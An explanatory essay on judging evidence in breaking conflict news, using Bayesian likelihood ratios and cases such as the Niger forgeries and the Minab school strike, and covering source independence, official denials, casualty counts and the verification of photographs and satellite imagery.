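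Tucker, following the philosopher Erik Olsson, considers it a fallacy to trust a source more because others agree with it. Propagandists can exploit this habit by running many accounts that appear to confirm one another. That is a serious problem, but the objection seems too strong when the sources are independent. A witness whose surprising story matches a stranger's has earned some trust. An assistant should therefore raise a source's grade only after checking that the confirming reports are independent.

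### Agreement on an unlikely detail

Two unreliable sources can provide strong evidence if they agree on something they were unlikely to agree on by chance. In an example from *From Unreliable Sources*, an investigator wants a seven-digit code and asks two people who say they can't remember it to blurt out a number. If both give the same number, and they haven't communicated, the chance of a coincidence is one in ten million. On a yes-or-no question, two people who are guessing agree half the time. Tucker calculates that seven such witnesses are needed to bring the chance of a coincidence below 1%. That is correct if all seven give one particular answer, but eight are needed if they can agree on either answer.

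Suppose the depot has twenty tanks, and two witnesses each have only a 30% chance of knowing which one exploded first and otherwise pick one at random. If both name tank 14, the probability that they are right rises from 5% to about 83%. If the same two witnesses agree on a yes-or-no question that started at 50%, the probability rises only to about 78%. The likelihood ratio is about 92 for the agreement about the tank and about 3.4 for the agreement on the yes-or-no question.

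The first calculation fails if the witnesses' guesses are not random. Both might name the largest tank because it is the easiest to see, just as Tucker's two people might both recall a local taxi firm's number. Agreement on a detail shows that the reports have a common origin, but the assistant still has to find out what that origin is. For the three similarly worded news reports, it was probably a shared text.

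Details from one source are weaker evidence. An honest mistake is unlikely to produce any particular detail, so people reasonably believe a newspaper that prints a winning lottery number, but a liar can choose the details. Curveball, an Iraqi defector in Germany, gave elaborate descriptions of mobile weapons laboratories, and Tucker argues that intelligence services believed him partly because of the detail. Each extra detail lowered the story's prior probability, and no independent witness confirmed the story.

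Tucker also discusses the philosopher C. A. J. Coady's puzzle of how a fairly confident jury can become surer after hearing a witness whose reliability is lower than the jury's confidence. The witness's likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, so any ratio above 1 raises the probability. If three independent reports have brought the missile claim to 0.94, a witness who is right only 60% of the time still raises it to 0.96.

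### Circular reporting

In *circular reporting*, a claim comes back by another route and looks like confirmation. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of US intelligence on Iraq (2005) describes reports that seemed to support each other but had a single origin. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about uranium sales from Niger to Iraq. One included the supposed text of an agreement for 500 tons. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the same deal. Anyone who had read the earlier reports could have taken the documents as confirmation.

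The documents were forgeries, and the CIA later concluded that the original reports were based on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the forgeries as soon as it reviewed them. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. State Department analysts had raised serious doubts in October 2002, but the CIA withdrew the three reports only in April 2003, after the invasion of Iraq had begun.

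Other governments and agencies made the claim look better supported. Britain published a similar claim about uranium from Africa in September 2002, and President George W. Bush cited the British government in January 2003. Talking Points Memo, discussing a US Senate report, describes many of the agencies' reports on Niger as "fruit of the same poison tree". But a 2004 British review concluded that Britain's claim rested on other intelligence, so not every report led back to the forgeries.

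Repetition can mislead even within one service. The WMD Commission found that frequent items on one topic in the president's daily intelligence briefing seemed to confirm one another, even when they all came from the same source. In Britain, according to a passage quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, two sources accounted for more than 80% of the human intelligence reports that materially influenced assessments of Iraqi deception and concealment.

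Agency credits, links and publication times can help an assistant trace such reports to their original source. Shared mistakes are especially useful, because two writers working separately are unlikely to misspell a street name the same way.

### The two-source rule

Many newsrooms try to prevent such errors by requiring a second source. The Associated Press's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* says the news agency routinely requires more than one independent source for anonymous material, as well as a manager's approval. Reuters' *Standards & Values* allows stories from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases and with special authorisation. An older version of the BBC's *Breaking News* guidance aimed for two independent sources but allowed exceptions. The UK desk could sometimes run a story from the Press Association alone, though it treated details such as a death toll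 with caution until it had checked them.

*AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* (Bauder, 2022) describes a failure much like the depot case. On 15 November 2022, the AP reported that Russian missiles had killed two people in Poland, a NATO member, citing only an unnamed "senior U.S. intelligence official". It is now widely believed that Ukraine fired the missiles, which were Russian-made, in its own air defence. The AP allowed exceptions to its rule requiring more than one source when an authoritative person in a position to know gave information so detailed that there was no question of its accuracy. Staff briefly discussed whether they needed a second source. Later that day they added a statement by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who also wrongly blamed Russia.

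Bayes' rule suggests that an editor sometimes needs only one source and sometimes more than two. Two independent sources with a likelihood ratio of 4 each raise a claim from 20% to 80%, but they raise a claim with a 2% base rate only to about 25%. A single source with a ratio of 50 is stronger evidence than both of them together. So the AP's exception is reasonable in principle, although it is easier to assume that a source is "in a position to know" than to check it. The main advantage of the two-source rule may be that it makes someone ask where the first source got the information, but this advantage is lost if the second source is a copy. A Canadian Journalism Foundation column notes that several news organisations' codes are imprecise about the rule, and that the two sources may be two other blogs.

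### What silence is worth

The absence of a report can also be evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing nothing if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing nothing if it is false. Silence therefore matters only if someone would probably have reported the event by now.

Suppose the missile claim stands at 0.50 and nobody has published photographs of missile debris. At four in the morning, with the depot still burning, the chance that photographs would have appeared after a real strike might be only 10%. The likelihood ratio of their absence is then 0.9, and the probability falls to 0.47. By the next afternoon the chance might be 70%. If there are still no photographs, the ratio is 0.3 and the probability falls from the original 0.50 to 0.23.

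An assistant must also allow for the limits of its search. If it had a 50% chance of finding the photographs once someone had published them, the 70% becomes 35%, and the probability falls only to 0.39. An assistant that cannot read the local press should give very little weight to finding nothing there.

News sites that cover the explosion without mentioning a missile also affect the depot calculation. If a site has a 0.6 chance of reporting a real missile and a 0.15 chance of reporting one that didn't exist, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.85, or about 0.47. One silent site lowers the result for three independent reports from 0.94 to 0.88, and seven lower it to about 0.08. A search for "missile depot" would return the three sites and miss the seven, so the assistant should also search for coverage of the explosion in general. The silent sites may be waiting for a second source,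 which would make their silence much weaker evidence.

A person's statement that they never heard of something works the same way. In 2002, a former prime minister of Niger told a visiting American envoy that he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state, and that he would have known of one. If that was true, his ignorance was good evidence against the deal. But a man hiding a contract would have said the same thing, and the CIA warned in its report that the people the envoy met might have wanted to influence the US government as well as inform it.

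### Where the numbers come from

An assistant can take the prior probability from a base rate, but in a new crisis nobody has a table of likelihood ratios. It can estimate the likelihoods from a site's record only if the record includes false alarms. For example, it needs to know how often the site reported missiles after explosions that turned out to be accidents, and few people keep such counts.

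People can also neglect a base rate they have been given. Madsen and colleagues told participants that the stock market had historically crashed in 5% of six-month periods. Before hearing from any economist, they put the chance of a crash in the next six months at 32% on average.

CIA analysts tried to test Bayes' rule on real problems decades ago. Zlotnick (1970), in *Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, suggested replaying past crises using only the evidence available before the outcome was known. This is a sensible test, but analysts who remember how a crisis ended may give the warning signs too much weight. Schweitzer (1976), in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, applied Bayes' rule to the Middle East and admitted that the analyses were less satisfying and impressive than those in two other studies.

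The result for the depot depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table gives the probability of a missile after one report, still assuming that a site reports a real missile with probability 0.6:

| Prior probability | Site reports a missile wrongly 30% of the time | 15% of the time | 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

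All these inputs seem defensible at four in the morning, and they give results from 0.18 to 0.89. An assistant that reported 0.50 without mentioning this range would overstate its precision. If the other two reports are independent, the central estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.94. Checking their independence is probably the best place to start, because the assistant may settle this within minutes by finding the original report.

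A common objection is that such numbers are arbitrary. Tucker replies that they need not be precise when the competing explanations differ enough in how well they account for the evidence. That reply holds for two strangers who name the same seven-digit code, but not for the depot, where reasonable inputs give probabilities on both sides of 50%.

Even rough numbers make analysts state assumptions they could otherwise overlook. Before the Iraq war, most US agencies believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets. According to the WMD Commission, some analysts called this a cover story and counted it as support for the centrifuge theory. But it would support that theory only if Iraq was more likely to say "rockets" when the tubes were for centrifuges than when they were for rockets. That is hard to believe, since a country buying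 tubes for rockets would very probably say so. The analysts also concentrated on whether the tubes *could* work in centrifuges, which concerns only one half of the likelihood ratio. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, so they fitted the rocket explanation much better. Writing down both probabilities would have made these mistakes easier to notice, though an analyst determined to believe in the centrifuges could still have chosen numbers that supported that belief.

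## What official statements are worth as evidence

Iraq's explanation of the aluminium tubes was very probably true, but on its own it was weak evidence, since a government hiding a centrifuge programme would have said the same thing. Many official statements in a crisis have this weakness. To judge one, an assistant should consider whether people in the body making it could know the facts by the time they speak (*access*), and whether the body gains or loses by what others believe (*interest*).

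Official bodies differ in how much they know about an event and in whether they have a stake in what the public believes about it. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center knew whether its warning for Hawaii was in force and gained nothing by misstating it. An army also knows a great deal about its own missile launches, but it cares very much what the public believes about them. An allied government that comments within the hour may have a similar stake but no direct knowledge of what happened.

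Offices of the same government differ in their access to the facts, and a spokesperson may know only what a commander chose to pass on. It can also be hard to tell which account serves a government's interests. In the depot case, a missile strike would embarrass the defence ministry because its air defences would have failed. But an accident would embarrass whoever stored the fuel carelessly in wartime, and blaming the enemy might win sympathy abroad.

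The most useful question about an official statement is how likely the issuing body would be to make it if it were false. That probability is usually harder to estimate than the other half of the likelihood ratio, the chance that the body would make the statement if it were true.

### Denials and admissions

Suppose the evidence so far gives a probability of 0.5 that the neighbouring country's army fired a missile at the depot, and the army then denies it. We assume the army would always deny a strike it had not carried out and would deny 95% of those it had. The likelihood ratio is 0.95, so the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.49. An answer should mention the denial, because users will want to know the army's position, but the denial should hardly change the assessment.

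Suppose a more candid army admits 30% of the strikes it carried out and 1% of those it did not. If this army admits the strike, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.01, or 30, and the probability that it was responsible rises from 0.50 to about 0.97. The admission is strong evidence even though this army usually conceals its strikes, because it rarely admits to strikes it did not carry out.

An army's readiness to admit strikes also affects what its denials are worth. The next table assumes that an army always either admits or denies, and that it wrongly admits 1% of the strikes it did not carry out:

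| Share of its own strikes that the army admits | Probability after a denial | Probability after an admission |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.99 |

A body that regularly admits its mistakes therefore deserves more belief when it denies one. It is hard to tell which row applies, because nobody can count the strikes that an army successfully concealed.

The 1% is also an assumption, and it is too low for anyone who might profit from a false admission. Armed groups sometimes claim attacks that others carried out. If the depot ministry changed its story and announced that a missile had got through, it might be admitting a failure or covering up negligence at the depot. If it would make that announcement 10% of the time when no missile had got through, the likelihood ratio is only 3 and the probability rises to 0.75.

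Admissions also tend to come with excuses, which should be assessed separately. On 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile crashed in Pakistan. Two days later, India admitted firing it and blamed a technical malfunction. The admission was against India's interest and has stood, but blaming a malfunction was not against its interest, and in August 2022 the Indian air force dismissed three officers for departing from procedure.

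### Official accounts that did not hold up

On 8 January 2020, Flight PS752, a Ukrainian airliner, crashed minutes after leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases used by US troops in Iraq, and its air defences were on alert. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault, and the head of civil aviation called a missile strike scientifically impossible. On 9 January, Canada's prime minister said that intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile, and news organisations published video that appeared to show the impact. On 11 January, Iran's armed forces admitted that they had shot the aircraft down by mistake. A commander of the Revolutionary Guards, whose unit shot the plane down, later said he had told his superiors on the day of the crash. So the state had access to the facts almost at once, although the aviation official who spoke for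 it may not have.

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone destroyed a car in Kabul. The US military said it had stopped an imminent attack by Islamic State, and cited secondary explosions as a sign that the car had carried explosives. Three days later its highest-ranking officer, General Mark Milley, called the strike "righteous". Reporters found that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. On 17 September, the military admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. It seems to have believed its account of the target at first, so the error came partly from a lack of access to the facts. The military's self-interest probably did more to delay the correction.

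**The missile in Poland.** The US intelligence official who told the AP that a Russian missile had fallen in the Polish village of Przewodów in November 2022 probably spoke before anyone had properly analysed its path. National interest is a poor explanation for the error, because the United States had good reason not to want a clash between Russia and NATO. The next day, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile. The correction may have come quickly because Polish investigators controlled the site and had no reason to protect Russia.

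On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion killed many people sheltering in the courtyard of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike, and news organisations around the world repeated this. Israel denied it and blamed a misfired Palestinian rocket. Photographs the next morning showed a small crater and standing buildings, which did not fit a large bomb. Within days, US, French and Canadian assessments favoured a rocket. Human Rights Watch reached a similar but tentative conclusion in late November, while the research group Forensic Architecture disputes Israel's account. The cause is not completely settled, but the first account had much less support than its prominence suggested.

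Israel's denial was almost worthless as evidence, but treating it as a sign of guilt would have been a worse mistake. Settling the question required other evidence, such as the crater.

The United States has taken much longer to account for the strike on the elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, US Central Command said only that it was looking into reports of civilian harm. That answer was some evidence that the United States was responsible, since a military that has not hit a school can often check its target list and say so. If a responsible military would give this answer 60% of the time and an innocent one 20%, a 50% probability that the United States was responsible rises to 75%.

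On 7 March, President Donald Trump said that Iran had carried out the attack, although Reuters had reported two days earlier that US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) then cited two officials on preliminary findings that the US military had carried it out, and Michigan Public (2026) cited one official for the same conclusion. These officials were anonymous, like the AP's source on Poland, but they were contradicting their own president, which makes a false statement much less likely. However, they may all have been describing the same preliminary findings, and some may have been the same people.

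*A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press article republished by 95.5 WSB, cites a US official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site. But *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault* (Pamuk and Singh, 2026) reports that by late June the Pentagon had not acknowledged any preliminary findings. At about the same time, Trump said, "I don't think it was us," but added that he had not read the Pentagon's report. By his own account, then, he had not used the excellent access to the facts that a president can have. In September, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States was responsible. As of mid-October, the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report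 on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

These cases cannot show how often officials are wrong, because they are well known for their errors and disputes. They are better evidence of how long corrections take. Some corrections never came, and the rest took between a day and several weeks, so a user asking in the first few hours would have seen none of them.

### Casualty figures

A death toll depends on who counts and what they count. A hospital counts the bodies that reach it, while rescuers count those they find at the scene. A ministry adds up reports from both and can easily count one person twice. Some tolls include missing people, while others include only identified bodies. In the depot case, the hospital employee who reported four deaths and the port authority that reported eleven could both be honest, for example if the port authority added seven missing workers.

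Death tolls usually rise at first, as rescuers find more bodies and injured people die. On 3 September 2024, Russian missiles hit a military institute in Poltava, Ukraine. President Zelenskyy announced 41 deaths that day. A month later the count was 59, including four people who had died of their wounds, and others were still missing.

The reported toll at Minab rose and then fell. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, has collected the successive figures. Iran's state broadcaster reported 40 dead within hours, and the education ministry reported 149 dead students the next day. Iranian state media later reported 168 deaths in all. On 9 April, the county prosecutor cut this to 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40% of the bodies could not be identified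 at first and that many families had to wait for DNA tests. Remains from one person can be mistaken for remains from several, which probably explains part of the fall.

Iran had an interest in a high figure, so the prosecutor's reduction is more credible than the earlier increases. Airwars found other sources for 152 of the 156 people on the prosecutor's list, and by October its own minimum was 157, including 123 children. Many of its sources are Iranian media, some of them state-run, so they are not fully independent of the government. But they include interviews with many named relatives, which would be much harder to invent than a total.

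Other people's figures did not reflect these changes. In March, OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026) used "a reported 168", the best-known figure at the time, and an assistant that finds the statement today could mistake that figure for a UN count. ASL19's figure of 160 children and five staff members does not match the lists of names, which have far fewer children and far more teachers. Many reports called the Minab school a girls' school, but boys studied there too, and by the prosecutor's count more boys than girls died.

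A toll can also fall because some of the dead turn out not to be victims. In November 2023, Israel reduced its death toll for the Hamas-led attack of 7 October from more than 1,400 to about 1,200, after concluding that some of the bodies were those of attackers. Sometimes a figure is wrong because it was relayed incorrectly. The figure of more than 500 deaths at al-Ahli seems to have come from mistranslating a report of more than 500 victims, a count that included the injured. Gaza's health ministry later reported 471 deaths, while US intelligence estimated between 100 and 300.

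The same officials may have reason to understate one death toll and overstate another. After a suicide bombing at a Kabul education centre in September 2022, the Taliban authorities, who were responsible for security there, reported 25 deaths, while the Associated Press reported at least 53. After a Pakistani air strike on a drug rehabilitation hospital in Kabul in March 2026, the same authorities reported at least 408 deaths, while the UN mission reported at least 269. The second comparison is weaker because the UN figure includes only verified deaths, and such counts are often too low. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a government that wanted to play down its own failure and play up an enemy's attack.

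### Whether to believe officials by default

The case for believing officials by default is that they usually have the best access to information and are accountable for their statements. A ministry can question its own units, read radar records and call hospitals, which an anonymous account can't do. Officials who speak on the record can lose their jobs over what they say, and legislators, courts or reporters can question them about it later. An assistant that distrusted every ministry would also rely on worse sources or tell people to ignore a valid emergency warning.

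One reason to doubt official statements in a conflict is that the officials are parties to it. Their access to information helps them mislead as well as inform, because they know which facts outsiders cannot check. Officials are also held accountable more slowly than news spreads, if at all. Nobody in the US military was disciplined over the Kabul strike, and an official who speaks anonymously may never have to answer for a mistake in public.

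Each argument seems right about a different type of statement. Most government statements are routine announcements, which officials have little reason to lie about. Denials of responsibility for civilian deaths are a small and unusual share. The default level of trust should therefore depend on the type of statement. This is especially important for AI assistants because language models tend to favour government sources.

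*Evacuation orders* are decisions as well as reports. An order issued by the responsible authority is in force, so an assistant mainly has to check that it is genuine and current. Whether the danger is real is a separate question, but even a 5% chance may be reason enough to leave if leaving means one bad night and staying could mean death. In a war, an army may order civilians out of areas it plans to attack. The army knows its own plans, so its warning is good evidence of danger, but its promise that a certain road is safe needs separate support.

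*Seismic data* deserve high trust, because instruments in many countries record the same waves and a false figure would quickly stand out. The first figures can still be wrong. Agencies initially put the July 2025 earthquake off Russia near magnitude 8.0, then settled on 8.8. Seismic stations near the depot might time the explosion to within seconds, but they could not easily show whether a missile set it off.

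Statements about blame should count for little if they suit the speaker and a lot if they hurt the speaker. Claims about enemy losses are weaker still, since an army has poor access to the other side's dead and an interest in exaggerating their number. In the fighting between Afghanistan and Pakistan in October 2025, Afghanistan claimed to have killed 58 people on the Pakistani side, while Pakistan reported 29 dead. Pakistan claimed to have killed more than 250 people, including Pakistani Taliban fighters, while Afghan figures were between 43 and 48. An army knows its own losses much better but has reason to understate them, so its figure is best treated as a minimum.

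### Why "officials say" can mislead

The sentence "officials say Iran struck the school" was true on 7 March 2026, because the president had said so, but it would have misled most readers. A writer can defend "officials say" because it reports only that someone spoke, but readers reasonably assume the writer has some reason to believe the statement. The phrase also leaves out which officials spoke, how they could know and what they stood to gain. Here it would have hidden that other US officials had told Reuters the opposite.

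An accurate attribution can therefore take several more words. For the depot, an assistant could write that the defence ministry calls the explosion an accident but has so far given no evidence, and that the ministry runs the air defences a missile would have had to get past. It should be just as specific about the news sites that reported a missile, and say that none of them names a witness.

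## How to weigh photographs, video and satellite pictures

Photographs of a small crater did more to explain the al-Ahli explosion than any government's statement, and video of a missile helped reporters work out who struck the school in Minab. Investigators call such publicly available photographs, video and satellite pictures *open-source imagery*. It can settle a dispute when there is little reason to trust either side, but it usually proves less than its caption suggests.

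### Five questions about an image

Someone who posts a video captioned "missile hits the harbour tonight" makes several claims at once. An AI research assistant should judge them separately:

1. Is the video authentic, meaning that a camera recorded it and nobody has altered it misleadingly?
2. Where was the camera?
3. When did it record the scene?
4. What does the video show?
5. Who or what caused it?

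Strong evidence on one question, such as whether a video is authentic, does not answer another, such as where it was filmed. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people shared a video of a large fire, claiming it showed an Indian attack on the port of Karachi. The fire was in Philadelphia, where an air ambulance had crashed that January. A forensic expert would have correctly called the video authentic, but it was not evidence about Karachi.

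Even when an image's place and date are settled, what it shows may be unclear. In June 2025, after Israeli and American strikes on Iran, satellite pictures showed damage to access routes and tunnels at the underground Fordo enrichment plant, as BBC's *Satellite images reveal new signs of damage at Iranian nuclear sites* describes. The pictures could not show the centrifuges under the mountain, and a leaked US intelligence document cast doubt on the strikes' overall effect.

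The cause is usually the hardest thing to establish from images, because they rarely show who fired a weapon. At Minab, news organisations used satellite pictures to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and video to identify the missile as a Tomahawk, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Neither kind of image showed who fired it, so the reporters relied on the fact that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The same reasoning would have failed in Poland in 2022, because Russia and Ukraine both used the type of Russian-made missile that landed there.

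### From the earliest copy to a point on the map

OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022) guides people who investigate human rights violations using public digital material. It advises them to look for the original source, which may mean tracing a file back to whoever uploaded or made it. If a post seems likely to disappear, they should save the most reliable copy they have and keep searching for an earlier one. They should also record a *hash value*, a code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Graphic footage is the most urgent to save, because it is often important evidence and platforms are especially likely to remove it.

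The earliest copy is valuable partly because its uploader may have filmed it and be able to answer questions. Its upload time is also the latest the video could have been filmed. If a copy of the depot video was online before the depot exploded, the video shows something else. The original file may contain *metadata*, such as the time, the device and sometimes the coordinates, but most social media platforms remove it and anyone with the right software can edit it.

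Reverse image search is the quickest way to look for earlier copies. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) explains that Google Image Search and TinEye turn a picture into a digital fingerprint of its colours, shapes and textures, then look for matches in their databases. For a video, the investigator searches for several still frames. An older match proves the footage is recycled, but finding no match proves little, especially if the video is an hour old or somebody has cropped or mirrored it. Anyone who calls footage recycled should be able to produce the earlier copy, which the people who dismissed real footage from Minab as old could not have done.

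The next step is *geolocation*, working out where the camera was. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* shows how Radu Casapu, a champion at a game of guessing locations from street pictures, narrows down a location. In one picture, a house with white walls and a red roof suggests Spain or Portugal. Trees that look like eucalyptus narrow it to northern Portugal or Galicia, and the wide, flat signposts are common in Spain but not in Portugal, so the answer is Galicia.

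Knowing the region where a picture was taken only gives an investigator a lead. To find the exact spot, the investigator compares fixed features, such as rooflines, masts and bends in a road, with maps and satellite pictures until their arrangement fits only one place. Aligned objects are especially useful. If a crane stands directly in front of a chimney, the camera was somewhere on the line that runs through both. A second pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross. Other people can check the match themselves, so it can be strong evidence even when the uploader is anonymous.

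Weather is mainly useful for ruling out dates. If it rained all night at the harbour and the streets in the video are dry, the caption is wrong. A clear sky confirms little because it fits thousands of nights. Investigators can also compare smoke with the wind. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), journalists investigating Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran modelled wind and smoke plumes from satellite data and combined them with geolocated social media footage.

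### Dating an image by its shadows

Shadows give a more precise estimate of the time. Bellingcat, an investigative group that specialises in open-source imagery, recommends measuring the length of shadows when their angle is unclear (*Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?*, 2021). Dividing an object's height by the length of its shadow on level ground gives the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A 4-metre pole with a 3-metre shadow gives 4/3, so the sun is about 53 degrees up.

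An investigator can calculate the sun's elevation from the ratio of an object's height to its shadow's length, without knowing the true height. In Cylab's *Shadow analysis #2*, a dustbin 388 pixels high has a shadow 394 pixels long, which gives an elevation of about 44.6 degrees. Measuring in pixels is risky, though, because a shadow that points towards the camera looks shorter than it is.

The investigator can enter the angle into SunCalc, a website that models the sun's position for any place, date and time. Suppose the pole stands at 40 degrees north:

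- The sun climbs to 53 degrees there only between late March and mid-September, so the picture cannot be from winter.
- On the longest day of the year, the sun is at 53 degrees twice, about 2 hours and 37 minutes before and after solar noon.
- The shadow's direction shows which of the two times is right, because shadows point west of north in the morning and east of north in the afternoon.

If the date is unknown, the shadow's length and direction together narrow it to about two dates a year. For example, the sun takes nearly the same path on 21 April and 22 August. Measurement errors widen each date to a range. If the shadow was really 3.3 metres long, the sun was at about 50.5 degrees, which shifts the estimated time on the longest day by about 14 minutes. Shadows can't identify the year, so you couldn't tell from them that footage was shot in the same week a year earlier.

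If the time is certain, shadows can also help show where the camera was, according to a guide republished by GIJN.

### What satellites can and cannot see

The *resolution* of a satellite picture is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, gives 0.7 metres for Turkey's Göktürk-1 satellite and 2.5 metres for the older Göktürk-2. The free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 metres at best. A fuel tank 40 metres across fills about 2,600 pixels in a Göktürk-1 picture but only about 13 in a Sentinel-2 picture. The Sentinel-2 picture might show that the tank had burned, but not a hole in its roof.

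The time between passes also matters. Göktürk-1 returns to Turkish territory roughly every two days. The American company Planet Labs has more than two hundred satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day. A satellite still almost never catches the moment of a strike, so analysts compare pictures from before and after to see what changed and narrow down when. If the last clear picture of an intact building is from Monday and the first of its ruins is from Thursday, the damage could have happened at any time in between. Cloud makes this interval longer because ordinary satellite cameras can't see through it.

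Radar satellites send out radio waves and measure the echoes, so they also work at night. Bellingcat used radar data from the European satellite Sentinel-1 to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. Radar is good at detecting changes to the ground or a building, but demolition can look much like bombing, and radar may miss a strike where the missile enters through a wall and leaves the roof intact.

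Satellite pictures can also come from an interested party. In spring 2026, Iranian state-affiliated media published satellite pictures of damage to American bases. By Kelevitch's account, the *Washington Post* geolocated 128 of them and checked 109 against Sentinel-2 pictures. The newspaper counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. This was a sensible way to use a suspect source, but it supports only the individual pictures, not Iran's choice of what to show, because Iran had good reason to leave out its misses. The reporters also found ten damaged structures in older Planet pictures that the Iranian pictures did not show, so Iran's selection left out some hits too.

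### When companies withhold the pictures

The *Post* relied on Iranian pictures because American companies had stopped supplying recent ones. On 6 March 2026, a week into the war with Iran, Planet began to delay new pictures of the Gulf by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and included all of Iran. On 4 April it began to withhold pictures of the region indefinitely, going back to 9 March. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do this (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). It still released some pictures case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, also limited access to pictures of parts of the Middle East, but said the government had not contacted it.

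Earlier, Planet and Maxar limited or delayed pictures of Gaza after the war there began in October 2023. In 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial pictures that the US government had bought. American law also lets the government order companies to withhold pictures, a power known as "shutter control" that it has never formally used.

Access has returned slowly. By early July 2026, Planet had restored roughly 250,000 pictures from 9 March onwards, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). Apollo Mapping, a reseller, told customers on 6 October that the areas it could not supply had shrunk significantly (*Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*). But in late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) still described access to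 Planet's pictures as partly restored, and said the restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

Planet's stated reason was that adversaries might use the pictures to choose targets. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argues that a two-week delay would have solved that problem and suspects that the pictures had embarrassed the government. A delay would probably have been enough for troops and ships, which move, but a picture of a damaged radar station can still help an enemy two weeks later by showing whether to strike it again. However, Iran had its own imagery, and Kevin O'Connell, a former US space official, observes that foreign competitors, including Chinese companies, quickly offered pictures of the same places. The restrictions therefore seem to have hindered journalists more than Iran.

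The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick says the first 24 to 72 hours matter most for checking a strike, and even Planet's first delay in releasing satellite pictures lasted longer than that. In April 2026, the lack of a satellite picture was therefore almost no evidence against a reported strike in Iran. An assistant should find out whether pictures were available before it treats their absence as evidence.

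### Synthetic and recycled images

One kind of tool for recognising AI-generated images is a *detector*, a program that looks for statistical traces of image generators and gives a score. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pictures from a crisis are synthetic, and that a detector flags 90% of the synthetic pictures and 5% of the real ones. It will flag 90 synthetic pictures and 45 real ones, so a third of its alarms will be false. Real performance may well be worse, because compression on social media can destroy the traces and new generators leave different ones. A detector also can't tell when real footage has been reused from an earlier event.

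Out-of-context and misattributed pictures are the leading form of media manipulation, according to Peterka and Bohacek (2025) in *Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata*. Early imagery from the Iran war mixed old footage with AI-generated scenes, so an assistant needs to check for both.

A chatbot's opinion that a picture is real should not be treated as a detector result. In 2025, a picture of the Philippine politician Zaldy Co drew more than a million views, and Google's AI search tool identified it as real. AFP traced it to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Google's image generator, Nano Banana (AFP, carried by RNZ, 2025).

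An invisible *watermark* is more useful. Google's generators add one, called SynthID, which Google's software can detect. After Maduro's capture, a picture showing the Venezuelan president between two American drug-enforcement agents spread within the hour, and Wired found the watermark in it. The watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool made or edited a picture, but many other generators don't use SynthID, so its absence shows very little.

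*Signed provenance data* records where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program that supports it records what it did and when, calculates a hash of the image, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the signature belongs to a known company or device and that the hash still matches, which it won't if even one pixel has changed since.

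A valid signature therefore shows that the file has not changed since signing and that a particular device or program made the statement, but the statement can still be false. Someone can photograph a screen, set a camera's clock wrongly or put a false caption on a genuine picture. The device can also have a flaw. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a user got a camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

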